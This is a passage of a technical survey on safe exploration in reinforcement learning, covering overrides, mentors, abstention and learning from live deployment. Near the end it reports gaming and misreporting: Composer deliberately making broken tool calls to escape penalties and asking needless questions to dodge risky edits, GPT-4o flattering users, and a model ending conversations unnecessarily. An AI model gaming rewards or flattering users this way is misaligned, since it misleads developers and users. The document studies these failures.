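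The agent practises inside its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the baseline would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would have earned from there. If the baseline would earn 20 and the agent can find a safe route worth 30, it has a reason to learn that route. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations makes the agent explore while it learns the task, so SOOPER doesn't need ActSafe's separate reward-free phase.

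Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove a regret bound of order Γ^(7/2) × √N over N episodes, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the system. The bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N, which is true for very smooth systems but not for all systems.

In five simulated tasks, the baseline came from a simulator whose physics differed from those of the test environment. SOOPER was the only method to stay within the limits in every task throughout learning, compared with SAILR and two standard methods that try to satisfy the constraint only by the end of learning. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when it had to swing up a pole using small greyscale images as input.

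One test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller made 60 decisions per second, with delays in steering and in position measurements. The baseline came from a physics simulator, and the car then learned on the track. In five repetitions, it ended with about twice the baseline's reward and satisfied the safety constraint throughout learning.

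This is better evidence than any simulation, since the real car can behave in ways the simulator does not cover. But it comes from one car and one short task, and people could return the car to the start after each attempt. Wendl and colleagues list learning without such resets as an open problem, along with limiting the chance of entering particular states. Their method limits average cost, so it can still allow rare disasters. It also depends on a baseline that is safe in the real world, and one from an inaccurate simulator may not be safe there.

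### Removing the override after training

A learner can come to depend on an override. If a filter silently replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, the learner receives the reward for the safe outcome, so training does not discourage it from proposing the dangerous action. Wagener and colleagues point out that some earlier methods never teach the agent to be safe on its own. This is a problem when the override needs something available only during training, such as a large computer.

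SAILR penalizes interventions. When the override is triggered, the learner records the episode as ending with a reward of −1 and gets no credit for what the baseline does next. The best policy under these rules never triggers the override, so removing the override doesn't change its behavior.

A real learner finds only an approximately optimal policy. Wagener and colleagues prove that if its total reward under these rules is ε below the best possible, removing the override adds at most ε to the chance of failure. With rewards of up to 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the total can be as high as 100. If the learner falls short by 0.01, removing the override adds at most one percentage point. A learner that falls short by 1 has learned the task almost perfectly by ordinary standards, but the bound then allows any chance of failure.

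The proof also requires that, wherever the override would reject one action, the learner has another that it would accept. Without this condition, a learner might collect a large reward on the way to a place where every action triggers the override, and accept the penalty at the end. The same policy would lead into danger once the override was gone. SAILR's rule meets the condition because the learner can always take an action at least as safe as the baseline's choice. If the backup is an external kill switch that the learner can't operate, designers have to check the condition separately.

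In their simulations, the final policies were safe without the override. SOOPER has no comparable theorem. Its safety guarantee covers the learner and the fallback together, and Wendl and colleagues report its results with the fallback in place. The learner needs the fallback less as the model improves, but this doesn't guarantee that the learner is safe without it. This hardly matters for a race car, because the fallback can stay on board.

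### Safe trial policies under human feedback

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. One version maximises helpfulness while keeping harmfulness within set limits. Developers commonly enforce these limits with the primal-dual method, but the model can exceed them repeatedly before training converges.

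Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy used during training to respect the safety limits. This includes the slightly altered copies of the current policy that their algorithm tries to find the direction of improvement. These copies must be safe too because people see their answers.

The method maximises

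helpfulness + η × Σ log(margin)

where each margin is the distance by which the policy stays inside one of the limits. The logarithm drops towards minus infinity as a margin approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier. With η = 0.1, the push away from the limit has a strength of 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01.

Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes answers, and evaluators judge whether each one is acceptable. The algorithm converts the share of positive judgments into an estimate of the margin and subtracts an allowance for error.
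2. Altered copies of the policy answer as well, using the same random numbers, so that differences between the answers come from the alteration and not from chance. Evaluators compare each pair for helpfulness and harmlessness.
3. The algorithm moves the policy in the direction that these comparisons favour, with a step so small that no margin can lose more than half its value.

With high probability, every policy used in the run stays within the limits. The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe by a known amount and that a known formula links people's judgments to the true quality of the answers. It also assumes that whenever the policy is close to one or more limits, some change would move it away from all of those limits at once.

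To get within ε of the best safe policy, the number of human judgments is of order

ε^(−8) + d⁵ε^(−7)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters. Chen and colleagues describe the leading term as independent of d. But it becomes the larger term only when ε is below 1/d⁵, leaving out constants, which for eight parameters is about 1 in 33,000. At ordinary levels of accuracy, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the larger term by 32.

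In a small artificial problem with six states, three actions and three limits, the new method never used an unsafe policy in ten runs of 2,000 rounds. A primal-dual method exceeded a limit in about two thirds of its rounds.

The second test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. Chen and colleagues froze the model and trained only eight added parameters for 300 rounds. They used scores from other language models to simulate 256 evaluators for each question. The primal-dual method exceeded the limit in 43.5 percent of its rounds, while the new method stayed within it in all three runs.

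This is a proof of concept and far from how companies train language models. With a single limit on harmfulness, each run needed about 157 million simulated judgments to adjust eight parameters. "Safe" also means that answers are acceptable on average according to the scoring model, so an individual answer can still be harmful.

### The price of caution

In the language-model test, the new method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method reached 2.94 by repeatedly crossing the limit. The new method's gain was therefore a little over a third smaller. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because some of the primal-dual method's gain came from unsafe policies. Its safe policies alone averaged 2.86, and compared with them, the new method's gain was about a quarter smaller.

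Some of the lost reward is temporary, because more data let a pessimistic agent certify better policies, but some of the loss can last. In the pendulum task, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than its less cautious competitors, even after exploration. With SAILR, the loss depends on how often the override would interrupt the best policy. For γ = 0.99, the bound on lost reward is 101 times the probability of interruption, so a 5 percent chance lowers the reward by at most about 5 points out of 100. Making the penalty for interventions 100 times larger gives better protection after the override is removed but doubles this bound to 10 points. Wagener and colleagues suggest using data from training to improve the risk estimates, so that the override interrupts good policies less often.

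Too much caution can stop learning. When Ma and colleagues fixed κ at 10, their agent often failed to learn the task. In Car-Racing, PPO-Lagrangian stopped violating the limit after its first 200 episodes, but it scored −3.2, below the 3.9 scored by an agent that drove at random.

The 2026 results suggest that an agent that starts with a decent baseline can stay within safety limits during learning without giving up much reward. SOOPER matched or beat every competitor that stayed within the limits in the five simulated tasks. But that comparison leaves out the competitors that broke the limits, so it doesn't measure how much reward the agent gave up for safety. The race car's doubled reward doesn't measure this either, because Wendl and colleagues compare it with the cautious baseline, not with the best the car could have done.

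## Asking a mentor or abstaining instead of exploring

In the room with two doors, an agent that must never enter a trap has to stay in the room forever. A *mentor*, a person or trusted system that can choose actions in the agent's place, can solve this problem if it knows which door is safe. The agent then learns what is behind a door without having to guess. It still has to decide when to ask, because the agent is of little use if the mentor makes every decision.

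### Mentee: asking in order to learn

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee as an alternative to the asymptotically optimal agents that, by their theorem, end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee gives every computable environment some probability and has beliefs about a mentor's policy. At each step, it either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

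The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Suppose it considers two environments equally likely, and the mentor's next step will show which one is real. It then expects to gain one bit of information. If it is already 99 percent sure of one environment, it expects only about 0.08 bits. The full rule looks at stretches of mentoring of every length m:

deferral probability = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × G(m, k)}

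Here G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring, and η is a constant that the designer chooses. The sum runs over all lengths m and over k from 0 to m − 1. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a probability. Including estimates from a few steps ago gives the mentor a chance to finish a stretch that teaches Mentee something only at the end.

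Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Mentee, both with probability 1:

- The deferral probability goes to zero.
- The value of Mentee's policy eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's policy, provided the agent doesn't become ever more farsighted.

The first result holds for the same reason that exploration fades in Inq, their asymptotically optimal agent. If the deferral probability kept returning to 1 percent forever, Mentee would gain unlimited information, which its starting beliefs rule out. The second holds because Mentee can eventually predict how much reward its own policy and the mentor's would earn, and it would change its policy if the mentor's were better. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, and Mentee may end up doing better than the mentor.

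Like asymptotic optimality, the second result compares policies only from wherever the agent has ended up, so it still holds if Mentee enters a trap. Suppose Mentee enters the room with two doors, doesn't know which is safe, and defers with a probability of 60 percent. It then has a 20 percent chance of going through the wrong door on its own. Its safety while learning therefore depends on how often and how safely the mentor acts, and on how well Mentee generalises when it acts alone. Cohen and colleagues claim only that its exploration is safe, and acknowledge that poor generalisation could still lead to its destruction.

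In their grid with traps, the mentor knew where every trap was and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee outperformed this mentor too, and deferred to it in only 6.7 percent of steps. The test favoured Mentee, because the mentor never made a fatal mistake and its actual policy was among those Mentee considered.

A mentor could instead veto dangerous actions, much like an automatic override. Cohen and colleagues prefer a veto when the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it disturbs the agent less. But a person may avoid a deadly sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not see the danger when an agent proposes it. Letting the mentor choose the action is safer in such cases.

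### Delegating when an action might be a trap

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning has a stricter rule for acting alone. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, behaves in it. The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
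- It takes a long-run optimal action with a probability of more than some ε.

An advisor can meet both conditions and still be bad at the task. If ten levers are all safe and only one gives a high reward, someone who pulls levers at random meets both conditions for any ε below 10 percent. An agent that always delegated to this person would never do well, so it has to learn which of the advisor's actions are good.

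At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it considers each one, and plans the best policy for it. Before taking an action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If so, it delegates to the advisor. It updates its beliefs after every step and permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

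In the room with two doors, the agent has two hypotheses. Either door A is safe and the advisor never uses B, or the reverse. Whichever door the agent prefers, the advisor would never use it under one of the hypotheses, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor may wait in the room, but with ε = 0.1 it goes through the safe door within ten rounds on average.

Cohen and colleagues describe the method as allowing an action only if the agent has seen the mentor take it in the same state. In the comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy says this is not quite right, because the agent may act if it is confident enough that the mentor *could* take the action, even in a state it has never seen. This is why the regret bound depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of states.

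Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the agent's planning horizon, which is 10,000 steps for γ = 0.9999. Ignoring all factors except H, total regret is at most of order H^(3/4), and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). This gives an average loss of 0.1 per step and 10 delegations at a horizon of 10,000 steps, and a loss of 0.01 per step and 100 delegations at 100 million. Unlike Mentee's guarantee, the bound compares the agent with the best policy from the start, so the loss from entering a trap counts in full.

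However, the omitted factors are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, they multiply the regret by at least 75, even if the theorem's unstated constant is 1. The bound is then uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 32 million steps.

### Why a longer horizon requires more caution

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that door A leads to the trap, and the good room gives a reward of 1 point per step. If the agent goes through A without asking, its expected loss is 1 percent of the reward it could collect over its horizon, which is 1 point for 100 steps and 1,000 points for 100,000 steps. If it asks and the advisor takes ten rounds to choose a door, it loses about 10 points whatever the horizon. The agent should therefore ask if its horizon is 100,000 steps, but take the risk if it is only 100.

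The threshold η controls this trade-off in Kosoy's algorithm. If the agent discards the true hypothesis, it may consider a trap safe, and the loss from this mistake grows with the horizon H. With a smaller η, the agent is less likely to discard the truth, but it keeps doubtful hypotheses for longer and delegates more. Kosoy's analysis balances these effects by setting η proportional to H^(−1/4), so η should be ten times smaller when the horizon is 10,000 times longer. The designer therefore has to know the horizon before the run starts.

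### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Kosoy's method needs a short list of possible worlds, one of which must be true. Plaut and colleagues replaced this list in their 2024 paper with an assumption about similarity. They measure how different two situations are by a distance and assume that

added risk from using the mentor's answer to a past situation ≤ L × distance to that situation

where L is a constant. They call this *local generalization*. Suppose an agent reads X-rays, distance is the difference in size between two spots, and L is 0.02 per millimetre. The mentor has said that a 3-millimetre spot needs no biopsy. Giving the same answer for a 3.1-millimetre spot adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk, but for a 9-millimetre spot it could add 12.

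The algorithm combines an ordinary learning method with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. The learning method predicts what the mentor would do. It trains on the mentor's answers to questions that the agent asks at random times.
2. The agent looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the predicted action.
3. If that situation is within a set distance, the agent takes the predicted action. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

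The learning method limits how many wrong predictions the agent makes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. With L = 0.02 and a maximum distance of 0.5 millimetres, each wrong prediction adds at most 1 percentage point of risk, so 20 wrong predictions add at most 20 percentage points. For a longer run, the designer sets a smaller maximum distance, and the agent asks more questions in total.

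Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. In their construction, the possible situations form a line divided into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others. With 10,000 sections, an L of 1 and a million steps, the wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But if the agent asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and makes about 450,000 wrong choices, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

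The positive result therefore requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that an ordinary learning method can learn. For example, the mentor might recommend a biopsy for every spot above some unknown size. The cases must also not be too concentrated around that size.

In a 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the method from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the agent with the mentor from the same starting state, so an irreversible mistake counts against the agent at every later step. Both the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero. They believe this is the first such guarantee for these environments. Their agent only has to match the mentor, whereas Kosoy's can approach the best possible policy even with a mediocre advisor.

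The guarantees weaken sharply as n, the number of features needed to describe a situation, increases. Over a run of T steps, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks the mentor a question shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is 3 percent with one feature, 10 percent with two, and 53 percent with ten. With a hundred features, it is 93 percent, so the agent might ask at nearly every step. The bound on average regret shrinks at the same rate.

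### Abstaining when nobody can help

*Learning When Not to Learn* considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of exactly 0, or commits. If it commits, it runs a policy that it learned earlier, and the reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy does well in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that situation.

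Ordinary bandit algorithms start by trying every option at least once, which can have an infinite expected cost in this setting. Suppose the distance from the familiar situation is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Suppose also that committing earns 1 minus the distance. The average distance is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, so a single commitment made without looking at the situation has an infinite expected loss. Waiting ten rounds before the first try doesn't help, because the eleventh situation is just as likely to be extreme.

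The paper's algorithm therefore commits only within a *trusted region* around the familiar situation. For a run of T rounds, the region has a radius of ln T, and the algorithm divides it into small cubes with sides of T^(−1/(n+2)). With one feature and 10,000 rounds, the radius is 9.2 and each cube is 0.046 wide. The agent abstains everywhere outside the region. Inside it, the agent commits in each cube until

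average reward so far + margin of error + L√n × width of the cube < 0

and then abstains in that cube for good. Suppose the average is −0.5, the margin is 0.3 and the last term is 0.05. The sum is −0.15, so the agent stops. With a margin of 0.6, the sum would be 0.15 and the agent would continue. It is therefore as optimistic as an ordinary bandit algorithm inside the region, where the worst loss from one try is about 9 points if L is 1.

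The bound on expected regret is of order

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers learning inside the region, and the second covers rewards that the agent misses by abstaining outside it. The total is sublinear for any fixed distribution of situations. But an agent that always abstained would lose at most T, and with one feature and L + σ² = 1, the first term alone exceeds T until about 24 million rounds.

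Caution cannot help if every situation is very unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* gives an example in which every situation is at distance T, and committing earns either 1 in all of them or 1 − LT in all of them. The agent can find out which only by committing, and a single bad commitment loses about as much as the whole run could earn. This is the same problem as the room with two doors, and the paper recommends abstaining throughout.

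The paper also concedes that no loss in its model is absolutely irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any single loss. This is why the trusted region grows with T. A loss of 9 points is tolerable over 10,000 rounds of trading, but a longer run does not make a patient's death more acceptable.

### Unsafe, absent and slow mentors

All the guarantees that involve a mentor either assume that the mentor is safe or measure the agent against a mentor who may not be. Suppose a mentor has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. Over 10,000 steps, the mentor has only a 0.005 percent chance of avoiding one, so an agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe has almost no regret as Plaut and colleagues define it. They reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application without one.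 They add that their bounds still limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe.

Kosoy raises a harder case, in which the advisor is safe only because someone else is expected to deal with a threat. For example, an advanced AI might be meant to stop other, dangerous AI systems. A human advisor could not do this alone, so the advisor's own policy would eventually lead to disaster. Kosoy has extended the method to advisors with a small chance of losing long-term value, and suggests relaxing the assumption of a safe advisor further by keeping the agent's behaviour statistically close to the advisor's.

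Mentors may also be unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* points out that supervising every AI system may become impractical as the number of systems grows, and that an agent may need to act safely before help arrives. In all the models with a mentor, the environment pauses until the mentor answers, so none of the guarantees covers decisions that must be made before then. The real race car described earlier made 60 decisions per second, so a person who took half a second to respond would miss 30 of them.

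Delay matters less when a person can repair the damage. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) describes a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and cannot get it back. The paper's algorithm learns to detect and avoid such irreversible states, and it asks for help if the robot enters one anyway. A person can then put the object back, so a slow response only delays training.

### When doing nothing is harmful

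*Learning When Not to Learn* warns that abstention can make a system too conservative, but it assumes that abstaining is always safe and does not examine cases where it isn't. A trading program can usually skip a trade at little cost, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash.

The bound requires this assumption. If the penalty for abstaining could reach 50 points, the agent could lose 51 points instead of 1 in each round outside the trusted region. If the penalty for abstaining were unlimited too, the agent would have no safe option in an unfamiliar situation. Designers could replace abstention with a fallback such as pulling over, but the fallback would also have to be safe in untested situations.

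### When the agent does not notice that a situation is new

To ask for help or abstain in unfamiliar situations, an agent must be able to recognise them. Suppose the risk of cancer jumped for spots over 3 millimetres. An agent that had asked its mentor about a 3-millimetre spot and compared spots by size would find a 3.1-millimetre spot familiar, but the mentor's earlier answer would be wrong for it. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the two spots would place them far apart. The agent needs to know only how far each new situation is from the nearest relevant past one, not the description itself. They consider finding this distance easier than constructing a full description, though far from trivial.

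*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggests how hard it can be to rely on a mentor. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, so the agent learned to run right. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, acted as the mentor.

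The researchers first made the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. This improved its results, but it asked mostly after reaching the far wall and finding no coin, and rarely when it passed the coin. They then used an anomaly detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those in the training data, which improved the results again. But an agent that asked at random times did clearly better than the agents that asked when unsure, and about as well as those with the detector.

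To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when to ask. The helper that received the game's images asked on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the agent's internal representation of the images, asked on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it, mostly near ledges, where coins often happened to be. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because it could earn full reward in training by running right. Measuring distance in that representation would therefore make a coin in the wrong place look familiar.

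This was one simple game, and a mistake meant only a missed coin. But the cause, a feature that made no difference to reward during training, could also arise in tasks where mistakes do real damage. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rule for asking must suit the method used to train the agent, and that agents need richer representations of their surroundings to notice anomalies early.

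## Learning from live use after deployment

A mentor answers when the agent asks. The users of a product react to nearly everything it does, usually without meaning to teach it anything, and some companies now train on those reactions. This is *deployment-time learning*, and it runs in a loop:

1. The company serves the current policy to its users.
2. It records how they react, for example whether they accept a suggestion, complain or press a thumbs-down button.
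3. It turns the reactions into rewards and updates the policy.
4. It releases the updated policy and starts again.

When a company improves a deployed system by learning from live use, each intermediate policy it releases acts on real people. A robot trained in a simulator, by contrast, can go through thousands of bad policies before it encounters anyone.

### A new model every two hours

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains Tab on what programmers accept and reject. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, showing it is worth

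0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show it only if p is above 25 percent.

Cursor trains the model with a *policy gradient*, a method that varies the model's suggestions at random and then makes the rewarded ones more likely. The calculation is valid only for data from the policy being updated, so after each update Cursor has to release the new model to see how people react to it. The method therefore requires users to interact with the intermediate policies.

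In September 2025, one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so if all of them went to the newest model, each version would serve at least 25 to 33 million requests before the next one arrived. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the higher rate came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. These are the company's own measurements, and they compare finished models, not the versions in between.

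The harm here is a distracting suggestion, and it is a passing stage. The reward penalises it, so further learning reduces it.

### Users who adapt to the policy

The theorems in earlier sections assume that an action in a given state always has the same probability of leading to each result. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that releasing a policy breaks this assumption, because people, institutions and other programs change their behaviour in response. They call this *endogenous non-stationarity*. In one of their examples, radiologists who work with an AI system lose some of their skill and confirm more of its suggestions, and the system then learns from those confirmations.

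Tab's simplified reward shows how this can change the policy that learning converges to. Suppose programmers check everything at first and accept only 10 percent of a tool's wrong suggestions. Showing a wrong suggestion is then worth 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, so the tool learns to hold them back. After months of good suggestions, the programmers check less and accept 70 percent of the wrong ones. Showing one is now worth 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45, so training encourages the tool to show them. The reward formula is the same, but the best policy under it has changed because the tool's good suggestions led programmers to check less.

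Trivedi and colleagues argue for a research programme and do not report an experiment. They also concede that the effect may be small for weak systems.

### Tay and GPT-4o

An early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, it imitated the conversational style of a 19-year-old woman and used people's replies to refine its model of conversation. By 25 March, Microsoft had taken Tay offline and apologised for its offensive tweets in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The company said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally released Tay again during testing on 30 March, and it tweeted about drugs.

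Tay's behaviour would probably have persisted, because people who wanted to provoke it were supplying its data and more tweets would have attracted more of them. The second release suggests that Microsoft had not yet removed the cause, but the accident was too brief to show much about where months of further learning would have led.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model more slowly, making five major updates in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For the April 2025 update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

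An extra signal can change which answer scores higher overall. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of 20 percent, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

The update did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a comparison between randomly assigned versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which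 took about 24 hours.

This harm was not temporary either, because a released model doesn't change until the company replaces it, and another round of training on the same signals would have rewarded flattery again. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A converged-policy analysis would have been useful here, since it only requires asking what kind of answer gets the most thumbs-up ratings.

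*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a production test in which the reward included a prediction of whether a user would leave a "Love" reaction. Three versions of a model were trained with no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight on this prediction, and each answered at least a million prompts. More weight brought more Love reactions, but the most heavily optimised version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Because this fault appeared with stronger optimisation, more of the same training would probably not fix it.

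### Composer in 2026

Cursor has since extended its method from short suggestions to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* a cycle that could deliver a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from use of the current version. Before release, the new version must show no significant regression on a set of evaluations.

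In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delay fell by 10.3 percent. The model also found two ways to exploit its reward:

- Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to make a broken call on purpose when a task looked likely to fail. It then escaped the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
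- Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question in place of a risky edit, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

The second fault would have grown worse. Jackson and colleagues say that the incentive to ask never reverses, and that the editing rate would have dropped steeply without intervention. The first fault would presumably have lasted as long as the discarding rule did.

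They also argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulator, because users who are trying to get work done will complain, which alerts developers to each exploit. This is plausible for code, because it either works or doesn't. It is less convincing for conversation, since the users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the model that flattered them.

### Language models that keep learning

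Most language models still learn nothing from use between releases. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this a waste and proposes a loop in which a model extracts lessons from its deployment, updates its weights with them and is redeployed. One obstacle is that users rarely give a numerical reward and instead write things like "that's too long".

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses people's follow-up messages to train a model. The method shows the same model the original request together with the follow-up and computes how it would have answered with that knowledge. It then trains the model to answer that way from the original request alone. Training this way on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, improved instruction-following without damaging other abilities. Training on a fixed collection exposes no users to the intermediate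 policies, so it cannot show how users would react to them.

A follow-up message can be a poor guide, though. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that one message may call for several changes that apply in different circumstances, or may give no reliable basis for any lasting change. A user who wants a shorter answer today may not want short answers to everything. *Learning on the Job* (2026) freezes the weights and changes only the agent's memory. After each task, its agents receive either confirmation that they succeeded or, if they failed, the correct sequence of actions. Because this feedback is clean, the experiment tests whether the agents can learn, leaving aside how noisy real feedback is.

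*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies noise by following small language models through 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. Each model attempts 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop or customer-service desk, and trains every night on the attempts that a judge accepted. When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse. This is the reverse of what a convergence theorem describes, where poor behaviour early in learning gives way to good behaviour.

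Kongsilp also built a separate model to classify users' reactions. Its second version mistook polite thanks for a failed attempt ("thanks for trying") for approval, and three of its five lives collapsed after training on such mistakes on the first night. A small error rate can cause this when most attempts fail. When Kongsilp tested this version on booking and ordering, a type of task left out of its training, it classified 8.1 percent of negative reactions as positive. If 25 of a day's 30 reactions were negative and the model recognised three of the five positive ones, it would accept about two failures along with the three successes, and 40 percent of that night's training examples would be wrong. Across 97 two-week lives, those with a higher share of failures among their training examples tended to end worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

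A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to those of a model trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of self-judging, apparently because clean lessons were scarce. Reading reactions correctly did not help in customer service, where customers couldn't see whether the agent had done the task. Of the lessons accepted there, 80 percent were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

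The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and the users were simulated, so the decay may happen at a different speed in commercial products. The customer-service result doesn't depend on model size, because no model can infer from a user's reaction something the user never knew.

### A budget for experiments

A company that wants to learn from live use can limit how much it loses in the process. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a firm that wants to try new designs for its website but can never afford to be more than 10 percent behind the revenue of its current design. They turn this into a bandit problem with a constraint. If the current design earns μ₀ per round, then after every round t,

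total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t

where α is the share of reward that the firm is willing to risk. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards actually received, which makes it easy to follow by hand.

Suppose the current design earns μ₀ = 1 per round, an untested option could earn as little as 0, and the firm's total must never fall more than α = 5 percent below what the current design would have earned. If the firm uses the current design for t − 1 rounds and experiments in round t, its total is at least t − 1. It needs t − 1 ≥ 0.95t, so the first experiment can take place in round 20. If that experiment earns 0, it uses up all the margin built up over the first 19 rounds, and the next one has to wait until round 40. If it earns 0.9, the next can take place in round 22.

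With a possible loss of 1,000 in place of 0, the first experiment would have to wait until round 20,020.

Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, first picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, as an ordinary bandit algorithm would. It then uses pessimistic estimates to check whether that option would keep the budget at or above zero. If not, it uses the current design for that round. With K alternatives, the constraint adds regret of order K/(αμ₀), ignoring logarithmic factors, and Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In their simulations with α at 10 percent, average regret eventually came close to that of an unconstrained algorithm.

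The guarantee protects the firm's total but not individual users. In the example, one user in 20 could get nothing. The sum also lets past gains offset later harm, as signed violations do in constrained problems. Suppose the firm finds a design that earns 1.2 and uses it for 1,000 rounds. It gains 0.25 of budget per round, or 250 in total, and could then earn nothing for 263 rounds in a row without breaking the constraint.

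The budget is also harder to keep when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a policy's long-run average reward can differ greatly from the reward it earns over a given period, because the latter depends on where the policy starts and what happens along the way. For example, a chatbot that has lost a user's trust may earn less reward than before even if it returns to its old policy.

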